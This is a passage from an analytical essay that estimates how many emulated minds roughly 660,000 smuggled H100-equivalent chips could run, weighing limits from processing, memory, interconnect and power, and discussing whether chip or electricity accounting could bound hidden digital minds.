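The number of minds the missing chips could run falls by a factor of 100,000 from the first row to the fourth. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the smuggled chips, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, spans a factor of less than six. A better chip count would therefore do little to narrow the estimate of possible minds until researchers know more about what a mind requires.

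Numerical precision matters less, but it still changes the results. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 is twice as fast, so all the results double. With 32-bit numbers, it performs only 67 trillion operations per second, so 660,000 H100s could run about 44,000 minds at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, or 44 at 10¹⁸.

Even 66 million is not a firm upper limit. Carlsmith compares his method to studying an old bridge to learn how many bricks would be enough for a new one, though a better design might need fewer. To calculate the maximum number of hidden minds, an authority would have to know the smallest amount of computation that could run one, and his methods don't provide that.

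### Memory and the links between chips

The table is based only on processing speed, but a mind also has to fit in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 660,000 of them would have 52,800 terabytes. Dividing this by Sandberg and Bostrom's memory figures gives far fewer minds for the two simpler kinds of emulation.

| Level of detail | Minds that processing allows | Minds that memory allows |
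|---|---|---|
| Population model | 660,000 | 1,056 |
| Spiking network | 660 | 6 |
| Electrophysiology | None in real time | 5 |

The lower figure in each row is the limit. For a spiking network, the memory limit lowers the number of minds from 660 to six, each spread over 100,000 chips. An operator could store part of a mind in a server's ordinary memory or on disks, but reading it back would take longer. The memory limit applies to emulations, and an AI system that did the same tasks in its own way might need much less memory.

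Experiments also suggest that memory is the tighter limit. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) identifies memory size, memory access and communication as the bottleneck for human-scale simulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for mammal brains. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), researchers simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs, taking 65 seconds to compute one second of brain activity. Memory largely determined how many neurons each GPU could hold.

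At that rate, 660,000 GPUs could run 47 such simulations at once, and each would cover less than six days of simulated time per year. The GPUs that ran the original simulation were probably weaker than H100s, so the missing chips should perform better. But the simulation was also much simpler than a brain, and nobody claims it was a mind.

Reading the memory also takes time. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading all 80 gigabytes of its memory takes 24 milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network advances in one-millisecond steps, so the mind would run 24 times slower than real time if the chip had to read everything at every step. Most neurons are silent at any given moment, so a good simulator can avoid most of this reading by accessing only the synapses that have just received a signal.

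Signals between chips are harder to speed up. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Messages between nodes averaged 357 bytes, but network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. Messages that small would use only about 4.4 per cent of a link's capacity if sent separately, so the software bundles those going the same way. It also uses the natural delays between neurons to send some signals before the receiving node needs them.

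Even so, the simulation sustained 24.44 quadrillion operations per second, about 1 per cent of those nodes' theoretical peak. If the missing accelerators also reached only 1 per cent of their peak, they could run about seven spiking networks, rather than the 660 in the conversion table. LineShine's design differs from theirs, so this is only a rough guide.

The need for fast links also affects where a mind could run. Suppose 3,300 buyers each had 200 of the missing H100e. Together they would have enough computing power for 660 minds at 10¹⁸, but no single buyer could run one at full speed, because each mind needs 1,000 H100e. The internet would be far too slow to link the buyers' chips. For minds that fit on a single chip, it wouldn't matter how widely the chips were scattered.

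Software can relax the memory limit. CerebroSim recalculates most of its synapses from a formula whenever it needs them, instead of storing them. Sandberg and Bostrom called an earlier simulation that used this trick "rather ill suited for brain emulation", presumably because no simple formula would reproduce the connections in a particular person's brain. Someone creating a new mind might not have that problem, at least until learning changed its connections.

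### Slower and faster minds

A mind that runs at a tenth of normal speed needs a tenth of the processing. If a mind running in real time needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the missing chips could run 660,000 minds in real time, 6.6 million at a tenth of that speed, or 66,000 at ten times that speed. In a year, the slower minds would each experience about 36 days and the faster ones ten years, but the total would be 660,000 years of experience in every case.

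Memory changes this trade-off, because a slow mind takes up as much memory as a fast one. An operator short of memory could save minds to disk and run them in turns. The number of minds that exist would then depend on disk space, which a chip account doesn't measure. If the law capped the number of minds, inspectors would have to decide whether a saved mind counted.

The missing chips could also run a more detailed emulation if it ran slower than real time. An electrophysiological emulation that needs 10²² operations per second to run in real time would fit in the chips' memory and run about 15 times slower, so the mind would experience one day in just over two weeks. An emulation that needs 10²⁵ would require about 19 times as much memory as the chips have, and even with enough memory, they would take more than four hours to simulate one second.

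Speeding a mind up is harder than slowing it down. More chips can do more work at once, but signals still take time to travel between them, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect those delays to limit a simulation's speed.

### Electricity as a separate limit

Running chips need power, whether or not anyone has registered them. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's 15 million H100e would draw over 10 gigawatts. At the same ratio,

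660,000 ÷ 15 million × 10 GW = 0.44 GW

This figure covers only the chips, at their maximum rated power. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling, which would bring the total to 1.1 gigawatts. This overhead varies between buildings. At the one kilowatt per H100 assumed earlier for a secret site, the total would be 0.66 gigawatts.

Inspectors could also do this calculation in reverse, using electricity use to estimate how many chips could be running. If a country could explain all but 100 megawatts of its electricity use, and the unexplained power all went into chips and none into cooling, it could run about 150,000 H100e. That is enough for 150,000 minds at 10¹⁵ operations per second or 150 at 10¹⁸. This limit would hold even if the chip records were false. It would also cover unregistered hardware, provided it was no more efficient than the average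 accelerator.

The limit is less useful in a large country. New York State's peak demand is about 31 gigawatts, and an unexplained 1.1 gigawatts would be 3.5 per cent of it. In China the same amount would be a far smaller share, and ordinary errors in the electricity statistics could hide it. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so inspectors would have to base the calculation on the most efficient chips available. They would also have to include private generators.

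### What missing chips can and can't show

Every figure so far assumes that all 660,000 H100e work and run only digital minds. But some will have failed and others will still be in crates. Most of the rest are probably running chatbots or recommendation systems, since Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to buy smuggled chips.

Suppose a quarter of the missing chips were dead or in storage, and 98 per cent of the rest were doing ordinary work (both shares are invented). That would leave 9,900 H100e, enough for 9,900 minds at 10¹⁵ or nine at 10¹⁸. An authority couldn't use these lower numbers as a limit unless it could verify the shares, which would mean finding the chips.

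A company that uses 1,000 smuggled accelerators to train a chatbot leaves the same gap in the accounts as one that uses them to run digital minds, so material unaccounted for (MUF) is no evidence that hidden minds exist. Inspectors would need other evidence to tell the two apart, such as an informant or a copy of the software.

Even if the MUF were zero, owners could be running hidden digital minds on recorded chips. The recorded stock was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If owners secretly used 3.3 per cent of that computing power for digital minds, they could run as many as all the missing chips could.

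Epoch AI's figures also leave out gaming cards and the chips in self-driving cars. Assuming each gaming card has a tenth of an H100's computing power, ten million of them would add a million H100e. Ordinary processors can simulate brains too. CerebroSim ran on LineShine, whose processors have 304 general-purpose cores each and come from none of the five large chip designers whose sales Epoch AI tracks. An account built on those sales would have missed that machine.

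Better software would raise the limit without anyone making or stealing another chip. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates assume no improvement in algorithms, though they say shortcuts could drastically reduce the computation needed. If the computation needed for a mind fell by a factor of three each year, the rate the MIRI draft treaty assumes for AI training, chips that could run 660 minds could run about 18,000 after three years. An authority would have to revise its limit whenever researchers found a more efficient method, and it might not hear about methods developed in secret.

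### A large hidden population or a single mind

Whether such a limit is useful depends on what the authority wants to prevent. If it fears a large hidden population, a rough figure may be enough. Running a million minds in real time on 660,000 H100e would require software that used at most 6.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per mind. An authority confident that each mind needed at least 10¹⁷ operations per second could conclude that the missing chips could run no more than 6,600 in real time, and could concentrate on licensed data centres, which have far more computing power.

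People who care mainly about the total amount of suffering might accept a register that can rule out ten thousand mistreated minds but not ten. They could argue that ten thousand is worse than ten, so ruling out the larger number achieves most of what anyone could expect from a register. No police force can prevent every kidnapping, yet governments still find it worthwhile to make kidnapping rare.

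Others would reply that a mind with moral status has a claim to protection no matter how few such minds there are. They might also distrust a head count because one mind running 100 times faster than a person could experience a century of mistreatment in a year. They would accept missing computing power only if it were too small to run even one mind.

A chip account is very unlikely to meet that standard. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, inspectors would have to account for every H100e in a stock of 20 million. If it needs 10¹⁸, the number missing would have to stay below 1,000, or 0.005 per cent of the stock, but even the universal register leaves 3.5 per cent unexplained. 660,000 missing H100e would be too few to run a mind in real time only if it needed more than 6.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and they could still run it slowly.
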